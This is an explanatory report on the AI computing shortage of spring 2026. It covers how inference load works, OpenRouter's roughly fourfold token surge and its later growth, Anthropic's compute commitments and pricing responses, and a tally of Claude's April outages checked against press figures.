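# The AI computing shortage of spring 2026: OpenRouter's token surge and Anthropic's outages

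## Why AI services can run short of computing power

In the spring of 2026, several companies that sell access to AI models began to ration it. The Economist's late-April article *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* linked the rationing to a shortage of computing power. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies, quadrupled between January and March. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started to throttle use at busy times in March and then began altering its subscription plans. In April its service was down for around 30 minutes a day on average. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shut its video generator Sora to free computing power for more lucrative uses, and Microsoft's code-sharing site GitHub stopped taking new subscribers for its programming assistant.

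### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often shorter than a word, and providers use them to measure traffic and bill customers. Training one of the most capable models can occupy tens of thousands of specialized processors for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, an interview with the policy researcher Lennart Heim. Once trained, the model needs more computing power, or "compute", for inference, the work of answering each request. Heim's rule of thumb is that ten times as many people, each using AI ten times as much, need close to a hundred times the compute.

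*An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes the two phases of inference. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in a single pass and stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, serves as the memory of one conversation. In the second phase, called decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read the entire cache for each new token.

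The two phases strain different parts of the hardware. Prefill requires heavy arithmetic, and one long prompt can saturate a chip on its own, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) points out. Decode needs little arithmetic but reads a lot of data from memory. For a single request, each step rereads the whole model to produce one token, so a chip that served one customer at a time would waste most of its computing power. To avoid this, a chip can read the model once and produce the next token for many conversations together, as *GAUSS* (2026) describes. When one conversation finishes, a waiting request takes its place in the batch at the next token.

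As *Mind the Delay* (2026) explains, the memory available for caches limits how many conversations a chip can serve in one batch, because each conversation keeps its own cache on the chip and that cache grows with every token. A cluster of chips therefore has one limit on tokens per second and another on conversations in memory. When it reaches either limit, users get slow answers or errors.

### Average demand and peak demand

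In an invented example, a provider's cluster can process 100,000 tokens per second, reading and writing together, and an ordinary chat message uses 2,000. Over a full day, an average of 30 messages arrive per second and need 60,000 tokens. That leaves two fifths of the cluster's capacity spare, so it would look underused in the monthly figures. But people tend to work at the same hours. At the daily peak, 60 messages arrive per second and need 120,000 tokens, so the cluster falls 20,000 tokens further behind every second. After an hour, the backlog reaches 72 million tokens and a new message waits 12 minutes. Once demand drops back to its average, the backlog takes another half hour to clear.

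*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests to one commercial platform and found that traffic peaked on weekdays, in the afternoon and evening by universal time (UTC). Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* gives Anthropic's peak hours as 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time, which is noon to 6 p.m. UTC in summer. These hours begin when the American working day is starting and the European one is still under way.

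The number of requests alone is a poor guide to how busy the chips are. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied two weeks of traffic on a platform with more than 10,000 chips. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, while chip utilization fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. Part of the gap may come from how engineers measure utilization, since a chip can register as busy while serving a half-empty batch.

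### Why agents use so many more tokens

Zheng and colleagues' platform serves agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools to open files, search or run tests. Each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far and the last tool's output.

Suppose an agent on the invented cluster starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, takes 20 steps, and adds 2,000 tokens at each. The first call reads 10,000 tokens and the last reads 48,000. Together, the 20 calls read 580,000 tokens, 290 times as many as an ordinary chat message. A run of *n* steps, with a starting context of *c* tokens and *d* new tokens per step, reads *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run of 40 steps reads 1.96 million tokens, more than three times as many as a run of 20. If one message in a hundred now starts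 a 20-step task, average demand rises from 60,000 tokens per second to about 233,000, more than twice the cluster's capacity, even with no new customers.

Measurements on real tasks give even larger multiples. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming problems from GitHub. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, mostly because they sent the same context to the model again and again. Token use could differ by as much as 30 times between two runs on the same problem, which makes the load hard to plan for. *CacheWise* (2026) examined sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found that for each request a person started, the typical session sent 20 automatically after a tool finished.

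Operators avoid much of this computation by keeping the KV cache from one call to the next, so that the chip processes only the new tokens. In the invented example, this cuts the agent's 580,000 tokens to 48,000. Average demand is then about 74,000 tokens per second, which is within capacity, but peak demand of about 148,000 exceeds it. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median request had 70,026 tokens of input and 188 of output, and the median share of input that came from the cache was 98.1%. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of agent designs, reports that two Claude Code sessions used to produce the paper read 1.6 billion tokens from cache over eight days.

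Caching lowers the price of repeated text but leaves the number of tokens unchanged, as *FlowPlan* (2026) notes. If agents with well-cached contexts account for most of a fourfold rise in tokens, the work for the chips can therefore rise much less than fourfold.

The cached context also has to stay in memory while the agent waits for its tools, which makes a busy cluster fragile. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions on a two-chip system at a rate it handled easily. The first token of an answer arrived in about 0.2 seconds. They then doubled the arrivals for ten minutes, and the system did not recover when arrivals returned to normal. The extra sessions had pushed other sessions' contexts out of memory, so the chips had to recompute them. This slowed every call and kept sessions open longer, which crowded the memory further.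 The wait for a first token rose to about a minute. Of the sessions that began in the following hour, 17 met the study's service standard, compared with 138 in a run without the surge.

After a surge of one third, the same system recovered within twenty minutes. In another test, a burst of short sessions caused the same collapse, and forcibly ending them restored service within two minutes. The experiment used only two chips running a fairly small model, so it is weak evidence about any outage at Anthropic. But it gives a concrete reason why a service that appears to have spare capacity can stay down long after a spike in demand.

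### What an operator can do when the cluster is full

The serving software queues and refuses requests automatically, so both measures take effect within seconds. Queueing disrupts users less if the peak is short. With agents, however, it can worsen the spiral just described, and turning some work away early may serve more people. In simulated surges of three to six times normal load, a system designed by Lu and colleagues turned away at most 2.2% of sessions and completed at least 95%.

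A provider can switch users to a setting that uses less compute within hours or days, because this is mostly a configuration change. ChatGPT's automatic mode already sends easy questions to a model that needs less compute. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here* lists steps that Anthropic took with Claude Code: it lowered the default amount of reasoning, temporarily removed some older models and switched off prompt suggestions. Alderson interprets these as attempts to free compute. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has given response times and users' feedback about token use as reasons for changes to the product, so the motive is debatable.

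Providers can write and announce a cap on each user in days. A cap can free a lot of capacity because heavy use is concentrated. In Zheng and colleagues' data, 5% of sessions produced 56.1% of the requests. Caps fall mostly on flat-rate subscribers because, as Heim explains, a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee. A cap that applies only at peak hours also moves work to the night, when chips have spare capacity. Caps can also lead to lawsuits. In November a US judge let key claims proceed over Anthropic's advertisements of "5x or 20x more usage" on its Claude Max plan, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*.

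AI companies can raise prices within days or weeks for customers without a fixed contract. OpenAI did a version of this in early April, when it moved business customers of its coding agent Codex from a flat price per message to a charge per token, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Heim thought the companies mostly preferred limits to price rises, so that everybody could keep using the product. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, saw pricing as a larger part of the response, and described Anthropic's limits and price increases under the heading "Anthropic does surge pricing".

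A company can free computing power by dropping a product, but this takes weeks or months because users need time to leave. It can also move chips from its own researchers to customers, within days if the hardware suits both jobs, but this slows progress on the next model. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. A shortage for customers therefore depends partly on how much computing power the company decides to keep for research.

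The remaining option is to buy more computing power. New capacity can arrive in weeks or months if another company has spare chips already running, but otherwise it takes longer. In April, Anthropic announced five gigawatts of capacity with Amazon, measured by the electrical power the data centers can draw. Nearly a fifth of it was due by the end of the year.

### Ordering before anyone knows the demand

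The supply of computing power can grow only as fast as the slowest part of its supply chain. The head of the cloud company Vultr said in a Wall Street Journal article, reposted by Low (2026), that buyers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, needs two to three years to build a factory. It also has reason to be cautious about building more because, according to Heim, a chip factory that runs below 80% of capacity ruins its owner financially.

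So an AI company has to commit to computing capacity a year or more ahead, while demand can change in a quarter. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion in late 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026, according to Tech Brew. To have enough chips in April, the company would have had to order them well before that growth was visible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that losing customers for a while is better than bankrupting the company by overestimating demand. Evans thought Anthropic had invested less in capacity than any other big lab.

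The prospectus Anthropic published in October, ahead of its stock market listing, helps explain the caution. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes much of its cloud spending whether or not it uses the capacity, while many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The cloud contracts and other agreements run for one to 20 years, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. When demand exceeds the capacity under these long contracts, Anthropic buys short-term compute at a higher price. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put that spending at $5.0 billion for a single quarter.

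Both risks were present in the autumn. Anthropic spent just under half of its revenue on compute in the second quarter. The share rose to 58% in the third, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). Yet the company was struggling to get enough capacity from the big cloud providers, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, published by its analyst Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. The question covered plan allowances as well as capacity caps, so some of those companies may have bought too small a plan.

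### Main events of 2026

Most of the rationing came between late March and late April. By early December rents for some AI chips were falling.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Weekly tokens on OpenRouter quadruple | The Economist |
| Mid-February | Frequent outages begin at Anthropic | The Decoder |
| March | OpenAI moves to close Sora | The Economist |
| Late March | Anthropic tightens session limits at peak hours | The Decoder |
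| Early April | OpenAI starts charging business users of Codex by the token | The Decoder |
| April 10 | GitHub announces new limits on its assistant, Copilot | The Decoder |
| April 20 | GitHub stops taking new Copilot subscribers | The Economist |
| April 20 | Anthropic and Amazon announce a deal for up to five gigawatts | The Economist |
| April 23 | Anthropic blames three engineering errors for Claude Code's poor performance and resets usage limits | Fortune |
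| April 24 | Anthropic announces a $40 billion investment by Google | The Economist |
| April 27 | OpenAI reworks its Microsoft partnership so that it can sell through any cloud | The Economist |
| May | Anthropic signs the first of a series of compute deals with SpaceX | Forlini |
| July to September | Compute costs reach 58% of Anthropic's revenue | Dina |
| October 26 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus | Kahn |
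| Early November | News of the ruling on Claude Max advertising | Constantin |
| November 19 | Anthropic lists on the stock market | Patience |

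## OpenRouter's fourfold rise in tokens

OpenRouter is a New York company, founded in 2023, that lets developers use hundreds of AI models through one account and one API (the interface programs use to send requests to a model). The developer picks a model, and OpenRouter forwards the request to a company that runs that model, then returns the answer. According to *OpenRouter* (Marks, 2026), the marketplace offered more than 500 models from over 80 providers in August 2026 and charged a 5.5% fee on paying customers' spending.

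Because the models run on the providers' chips, a jump in OpenRouter's traffic does not mean that its own systems were under strain. The Economist mentioned the marketplace only as a sign of demand, and its examples of rationing came from Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. When one provider of a model fails, OpenRouter can send the request to another. *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026), a post by Menlo Ventures, an OpenRouter investor, gives this as a reason to use the marketplace. Part of the rise could therefore be existing use that moved from failing or overloaded services. No published figures separate that use from new demand.

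### What OpenRouter counts

Most press figures come from a public page, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), which adds up the tokens in each model's prompts and answers. The totals leave out requests that a user or an app keeps private. They also leave out requests that customers send straight to a model company's own API, which OpenRouter cannot see, such as those from a programmer running Claude Code on an Anthropic subscription. Tokens from people trying out free models count the same as tokens from paying customers.

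The amount of text in a token also varies a little between models, because companies split text differently. OpenRouter uses the token counts that each provider reports, so the same document can come to more tokens with one model than with another.

OpenRouter has published two long studies of its traffic. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 100 trillion tokens up to November 2025. Some of the researchers work at OpenRouter and the others at Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter. They had no access to the text of prompts or answers, and worked from a record of each request, with its time, model, provider and token counts. To sort requests by subject, OpenRouter ran a Google classifier on about 0.25% of them, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. It did this only for users who had accepted a discount in return for sharing data.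 The study assigned each request to the country of the account's billing address.

A 0.25% sample of billions of requests is large enough. Consent is a bigger problem, because companies with sensitive code have more reason to refuse the discount, and their work may differ from that of companies that accept it. These limits affect the breakdowns by subject much more than the total number of tokens, which OpenRouter logs directly. The sequel, OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 through November 2026.

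### Did weekly tokens quadruple?

The Economist did not say which weeks it compared. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology site, puts early January at 6.4 trillion tokens a week. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) describes 137 trillion tokens in early September as 20 times the level at the start of the year, which implies a slightly higher base of about 6.9 trillion. A fourfold rise from 6.4 trillion would be 25.6 trillion.

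OpenRouter's weekly token count had not reached four times its January figure by the third week of March. AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* (2026) gives 20.4 trillion tokens for March 16 to 22, which is 3.2 times the January figure. But the count had grown by 20.7% in that week, and at the same pace it would have reached 24.6 trillion the next week and nearly 30 trillion the week after. So it probably passed the fourfold mark in the week that began on March 30. OpenRouter's data service labels a week by its first day, so a chart would show that week under March, although five of its seven days fell in April. This seems the most plausible origin of the claim.

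The week chosen was unusual. According to CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), a free version of Qwen3.6 Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, launched that Thursday and processed 4.6 trillion tokens by the end of the week. If the week's total was about 25.6 trillion, the free version accounted for 18% of it.

Measuring from December, without the free offer, gives a similar multiple. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of December 1, and 20.4 trillion is 3.8 times that. *Leading OpenRouter's Series B* (2026), a May 26 post by the investor CapitalG, gives a figure of over 25 trillion tokens a week, five times the level of six months earlier, which implies about 5 trillion a week in late November.

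The figures are consistent, but the growth was very uneven. Reports in February put the week to February 9 at 13 trillion tokens, double the level in early January, about five weeks before. The count then rose to roughly 25 trillion around the start of April and changed little over the next two months. Vendor totals in Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an analysis of the rankings page, imply an average of 19 trillion a week for the four weeks to April 14, or about 24 trillion if the data include only the start of the fourth week. Menlo Ventures' annual rate of 1.5 quadrillion in late May equals about 29 trillion a week.

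| Week | Tokens (trillions) | Multiple of early January | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | about 4.7 | 0.7 | OpenRouter |
| December 1, 2025 | 5.4 | 0.8 | OpenRouter |
| Early January 2026 | 6.4 | 1 | DoNews |
| March 9 to 15 | about 16.9 | 2.6 | AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide |
| March 16 to 22 | 20.4 | 3.2 | AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide |
| Four weeks to April 14 (average) | 19 to 24 | 3.0 to 3.7 | Codesota |
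| Late May | 25 to 29 | 3.9 to 4.5 | CapitalG, Menlo Ventures |
| Week to August 23 | 93.4 | 15 | DoNews |
| Early September | 137 | 21 | EconoTimes |
| November 9 | 182 | 28 | OpenRouter |
| November 23 | 250 | 39 | OpenRouter |

Marks cites more than a trillion tokens a day by December 2025, or at least 7 trillion a week, well above the 5.4 trillion in OpenRouter's later study. The trillion may describe a few unusually busy days, or the two figures may cover different traffic. Measured from 7 trillion, weekly tokens grew only 2.9-fold by March 22. A more careful claim would be that weekly tokens roughly tripled between early January and the third week of March, and roughly quadrupled if the comparison runs two weeks longer.

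### Agents and OpenClaw

The shift from human to agent use on OpenRouter fits the timing of the surge. OpenRouter scores each API key (the credential a program uses to identify itself) on seven signals, such as how often it calls tools and how quickly one request follows another. It counts high-scoring keys as agents and low-scoring ones as humans. Agents began using more tokens than humans in the week of February 2, halfway through the surge.

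Agents sent about 19% of all tokens in December, or roughly 1 trillion a week. If they sent about half of the 13 trillion reported for early February, their use grew about sixfold in two months, and that growth made up about 70% of the total increase. The estimate is rough because OpenRouter also has a class of mixed keys, and a key classified as an agent can have a person watching every step.

The number of agents may have grown much more slowly than their token use. In October, the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, most of them repeated context, while the average human request carried about 3,500. By November, agents made 21% of requests but used 79% of tokens.

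Much of this work is programming. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late that year, before talk of a shortage began. The 11% figure is uncertain because consistent subject labels only began in May 2025. But the average prompt also quadrupled in length, from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and measuring length doesn't require labels. They traced most of that growth to requests about code, which often exceeded 20,000 tokens.

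OpenClaw was the best-known new source of demand. It is an open-source agent that connects to a person's messaging apps and runs commands, browses the web, manages files or sends email on request. Marks describes it as the most active application on OpenRouter, with 20.4 trillion tokens as of April 2026. Interpolating between the weekly figures gives roughly 200 trillion tokens for the whole marketplace from early January to mid-April. If OpenClaw's total built up over the same months, it made up about a tenth of the traffic and perhaps a sixth of the growth above January's level, so most of the rise came from elsewhere. The 20.4 trillion excludes usage by people who ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription, which Anthropic stopped allowing in the spring.

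OpenClaw had lost its lead by mid-September, when it ranked eighth among the applications that let OpenRouter track them. The leader, another open-source agent called Hermes Agent, used almost nine times as many tokens.

### Cheap Chinese models

Token prices matter more when agents reread long contexts, and the cheapest capable models mostly came from China. Many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so several providers compete to serve the same model. In Codesota's mid-April snapshot, the average price per million tokens was $7.95 for Anthropic's models and $5.25 for OpenAI's. Among Chinese companies, it was $0.48 for MiniMax, $0.30 for DeepSeek and $0.16 for StepFun. OpenClaw's users used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash most in April, and its free version had ranked second on the whole marketplace in the third week of March.

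Chinese models accounted for 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens used by the ten most used models on OpenRouter, or 61%, according to Aigazine's *Chinese AI Models Account for 61% of OpenRouter Token Usage*. In February, *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) described this 61% as a share of all tokens.

The March coverage contained the same confusion. Science and Technology Daily's *Token Surge Drives Chinese AI Models' Rise* (2026) gave 7.36 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 3.54 trillion for American ones in the week of March 16. Together these make up just over half of the 20.4 trillion total, so smaller models must account for the rest. The known Chinese share of the total was 36%. AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide gave the same Chinese figure but only 2.95 trillion for American models, so it reported a 10% fall in American tokens where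 Science and Technology Daily reported a 7% rise.

Codesota's figures are better for this purpose because they include a category for the smaller vendors. Chinese companies had 52% of tokens over the four weeks to mid-April, up from 15% a year earlier. This shift is weak evidence of the load on Anthropic, because requests for Chinese models do not run on the capacity reserved for Claude. They could affect Anthropic only indirectly, by raising demand for the same kinds of chips.

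### Tokens and spending

In the same snapshot, Anthropic accounted for 12.3% of the tokens and 46.3% of the estimated spending. The six largest Chinese vendors accounted for 52% of the tokens and 22% of the spending.

Codesota calculated the dollar figures by multiplying each vendor's tokens by an average catalog price, and the result is probably too high. It implies that customers were spending about $40 million a week, but Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (2026) estimates OpenRouter's annualized revenue in March at $50 million, which at a 5.5% fee corresponds to only about $17 million of customer spending a week. Discounts for cached text may explain much of the gap, since a fresh input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one, according to OpenRouter. Anthropic's true share could therefore be some percentage points above or below 46.3%. OpenRouter's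 own data for November still support the general pattern: closed models, whose makers do not release the weights, took nearly three quarters of spending with about a quarter of the tokens.

Spending also grew more slowly than tokens during the surge. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter's annualized revenue rose 2.6-fold, from $19 million at the end of 2025 to $50 million in March. This is arguably a better figure for judging a shortage of computing power than the fourfold rise in tokens, because small models do less arithmetic per token than large ones and their prices reflect that. However, prices also include profit, and free offers distort them. Early January also had plenty of free use. Paid tokens grew 52-fold between then and late November, when the total was 250 trillion, so at most 4.8 trillion of January's 6.4 trillion tokens were paid for.

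Claude sales through OpenRouter were only a small part of Anthropic's business. Even at Codesota's high prices, they came to a rate of about $1 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $30 billion in April.

### Compared with OpenAI's API

OpenAI's traffic is much larger than OpenRouter's but grew more slowly. Its API handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October and 15 billion by the end of March, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by The Decoder. That works out to about 60 trillion tokens a week in October and 151 trillion in March. Traffic therefore grew to 2.5 times its October level in five to six months, or by 17% to 20% a month. OpenRouter grew by about 43% a month between mid-November and the third week of March, and a fourfold rise in three months would be 59% a month.

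So the figure that made the news came from an unusually fast-growing part of the market. OpenAI's API grew at a slower rate, but its weekly volume rose by about 91 trillion tokens over the period measured, nearly six times OpenRouter's increase over its own period. Even growth of a fifth every month is very hard to serve for companies that have to order data centers a year or more ahead.

Estimates of OpenRouter's market share vary widely. Menlo Ventures, which benefits from a high estimate, put OpenRouter's volume at 20% to 40% of OpenAI's in May. Even the bottom of that range looks slightly high, since OpenAI's API alone was processing tokens at a rate of 7.9 quadrillion a year at the end of March. SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*, based on an interview with OpenRouter's chief operating officer, puts its share at roughly 1% of the world's inference. That is more plausible,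 because the head of China's National Data Administration put the country's daily use at 140 trillion tokens in March, or 980 trillion a week, and OpenRouter's total was 2% of that.

Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter's traffic a representative cross-section of how people use language models. This may be fair for the kinds of work people do, but it is harder to accept for growth rates or market shares. Marks notes that OpenRouter's customers are mostly individual developers and young companies. They can change models by editing one line of code, so they follow new releases and free offers quickly. Large companies often buy directly from a model maker or a cloud provider. The traffic also excludes people who run small models on their own machines, as Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge.

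### From summer to late November

The quadrupling of early 2026 now looks minor. By November 23 the weekly count was ten times the level of late May.

Free offers kept causing jumps. In the week to August 23, the total grew by 18.1 trillion tokens, and DoNews attributed more than half of that growth to Ox Alpha, an anonymous free model that had been available for three days. By mid-September, Ox Alpha had dropped out of the ten most used models. The weekly total probably dipped as well. It was 137 trillion tokens in early September, but OpenRouter notes that every full week since September 28 has exceeded the 127 trillion tokens of the entire previous year, which suggests that at least one week in between did not.

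Most of the later growth was in cheap models. Open-weight models had 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that use of Chinese models rose sevenfold between March and August, while OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60%. Tokens used by agents cost $1.00 per million in early January and 12 cents per million in the week of November 9. Across all paying customers, token use rose 52-fold between early January and late November, while spending rose 8.4-fold.

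By early December, rental prices for some AI chips were falling even though the token count was 39 times its January level. A rising count alone is therefore poor evidence of a shortage.

### Tokenmaxxing

The Economist opened its article with "tokenmaxxing", a contest in which technology workers used as many tokens as possible to prove how keenly they had taken up AI. If people were using tokens to impress their colleagues, token counts overstate how much computing power they needed, and the demand behind the shortage could vanish when the fashion passed. Even CapitalG, which had just invested in OpenRouter, said tokenmaxxing probably would not last. It blamed bosses who had told their staff to use AI without asking what for.

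Wasted tokens could still have caused the outages and limits in the spring, because a chip takes just as long to produce a pointless token as a useful one. The waste matters much more to companies signing contracts for future capacity, which need to know whether customers will still want that capacity in five years.

Nobody has measured how many tokens people used for show. Many of the contests probably took place on employers' accounts with Anthropic or OpenAI, which OpenRouter's data would not include. The spread of agents with long contexts can account for most of the rise in that data without any use for show. The tenfold growth since May is weaker evidence than it seems, because wasteful use can grow too, and it costs nothing on a free model.

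Spending is a better test, and it has begun to level off. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that in the latest four-week comparison, in November, paid tokens rose 39% while spending hardly changed. OpenRouter thinks customers may be watching their costs more closely as the appeal of tokenmaxxing fades. The figures are consistent with that, since a company that moves routine work to a cheaper model can use far more tokens and pay the same, while someone trying to top an office ranking has little reason to care about the bill.

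## Claude's outages in spring 2026

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February and more than $30 billion in April. Revenue is only a rough guide to the load on Claude, because free users and flat-rate subscribers can use it more without paying more.

When Anthropic announced its agreement with Amazon in April, it reported faster growth in demand from companies and developers and a sharp rise in use by consumers on free and paid plans. Some of those consumers arrived after the company's public dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. The announcement does not mention the dispute or say how many new users there were, so it is unclear how much of the load these consumers added.

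Claude became less reliable over the same months. A Wall Street Journal article, reposted by Low (2026) in *AI's Computing Power Demand Exhausts Global Supply, Constraining Growth*, gives Anthropic's own figures for its API's uptime, the share of time the API worked.

| Period | API uptime | Average downtime per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 99.82% | 2.6 minutes |
| November | 99.73% | 3.9 minutes |
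| December | 99.81% | 2.7 minutes |
| January 2026 | 99.53% | 6.8 minutes |
| February | 99.24% | 10.9 minutes |
| March | 98.32% | 24.2 minutes |
| April 1 to 8 | 99.35% | 9.4 minutes |

The Journal dated the frequent outages from mid-February. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) records an incident on February 16 that stayed open for more than three hours. But downtime had already more than doubled in January, and from December to March it rose ninefold, much faster than revenue. The cause could have been a system close to its limit or engineers changing it in a hurry. Downtime was lower in early April, just after Anthropic tightened session limits at peak hours, but eight days are too few to attribute the improvement to those limits.

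### The April record

The main record of faults is Anthropic's public page, *Claude Status*. The company opens an entry when it notices a problem, posts updates, and closes the entry once it judges that the service has recovered. Several monitoring companies, including IsDown and Pingoru, copy these entries. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) counts 49 incidents in April across all products. Another copy, *Incident History* (2026), preserves the entries from around the start of April.

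The table lists 25 faults from these records and leaves out a few small ones, such as a problem with developer sign-ups. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic's large, medium and small models, and Claude.ai is its chat service. An asterisk means the length is how long the entry stayed open, because Anthropic did not give the times of the errors.

| Date | Length | What failed | Stated cause | Source |
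|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 to April 1 | 12 h 7 min | Some requests to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 timed out | Not given | *Incident History* |
| April 1 | 47 min* | Haiku 4.5 | Not given | *Incident History* |
| April 1 | 1 h 34 min* | Opus 4.6 in Claude.ai, the API and Claude Code | Not given | Pingoru |
| April 4 | 22 min | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in most products | Not given | Pingoru |
| April 6 | 1 h 30 min | Login to Claude.ai and Claude Code, some chats | Not given | Anthropic |
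| April 7 | 40 min | Login to Claude.ai and Claude Code | Not given | Pingoru |
| April 8 | 19 min | Login to Claude.ai, Claude Code and the developer console | Not given | IsDown |
| April 10 | 21 min* | All models except Opus 4.6 | Not given | Pingoru |
| April 13 | 48 min | Login to Claude.ai and Claude Code | Not given | IsDown |
| April 14 | 5 h 54 min* | Usage reports for administrators | Not given | IsDown |
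| April 15 | 2 h 49 min* | Claude.ai, login to Claude Code and, briefly, the API | Not given | Anthropic |
| April 16 | 1 h 23 min | Opus 4.6 | Not given | Anthropic |
| April 19 | 1 h 16 min* | Opus 4.6 | Not given | Anthropic |
| April 20 | 1 h 11 min* | Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Pingoru |
| April 23 | 12 min | Opus 4.7 | Not given | Anthropic |
| April 24 | 39 min* | Sonnet 4.6 | Not given | Pingoru |
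| April 24 | 11 min, in three spells | Opus 4.7 | Not given | Pingoru |
| April 25 | 35 min | Opus 4.7 | Not given | *Incident History* |
| April 25 | 50 min* | Claude Code crashed on startup | Faulty version of the program | *Incident History* |
| April 25 | 49 min* | Opus 4.7 | Not given | *Incident History* |
| April 25 | 3 h 14 min* | Opus 4.7 | Not given | Anthropic |
| April 28 | 17 min | Sonnet 4.5, in the API only | Not given | Anthropic |
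| April 28 | 1 h 18 min | Claude.ai unreachable, login errors in the API and Claude Code | Not given | Anthropic |
| April 30 | 30 min* | Claude.ai and the API unavailable | Not given | Pingoru |
| April 30 | 51 min* | Haiku 4.5 | Not given | Pingoru |

Anthropic often wrote that it had identified the problem, but it published a cause for only one of the 25.

The outage of April 15 was among the most disruptive. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026), it began shortly before 15:00 UTC (8 a.m. in California). The API recovered within about ten minutes. Claude.ai then went down completely, and people could not log in to Claude Code, although those already logged in could keep working.

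Two reporters followed the outage for TechRadar's *Claude was down* (2026). The Claude.ai page loaded normally, but prompts failed with a message that the service was busy. A free account showed a notice that it had reached its daily limit, though nobody had used it that day. The reporters' Pro account worked again before the free one. Downdetector, which collects user complaints, received more than 5,100 reports at the peak.

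### Thirty minutes a day

The Economist's figure is an average and does not mean that there was one half-hour failure every day. The 25 faults in the table fell on 17 days of April, with four on April 25. Some of the other days probably had faults too, since the table includes only about half of the incidents that Pingoru counted. "Daily outages" is therefore a fair description of the average, but it is unproven that Claude had an outage every day.

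An average of 30 minutes of downtime a day means 97.9% uptime. The Decoder repeats the Journal's figure of 98.95% uptime for the API over the 90 days to April 8, or about 15 minutes of downtime a day. Established cloud companies typically promise 99.99%, which allows less than nine seconds a day. The API was down about 100 times as long.

The Economist did not explain how it reached 30 minutes. The faults in the table that shut people out of Claude.ai, either at login or because the site was down, lasted 7.9 hours in total, or 16 minutes a day. Adding the faults in particular models, but not the twelve hours of timeouts at the start of the month, gives 43 minutes a day. That figure counts an hour without Opus 4.6 as a full hour of outage, even though customers could have switched to another model. So 30 minutes is reasonable if the count includes only some of the model faults.

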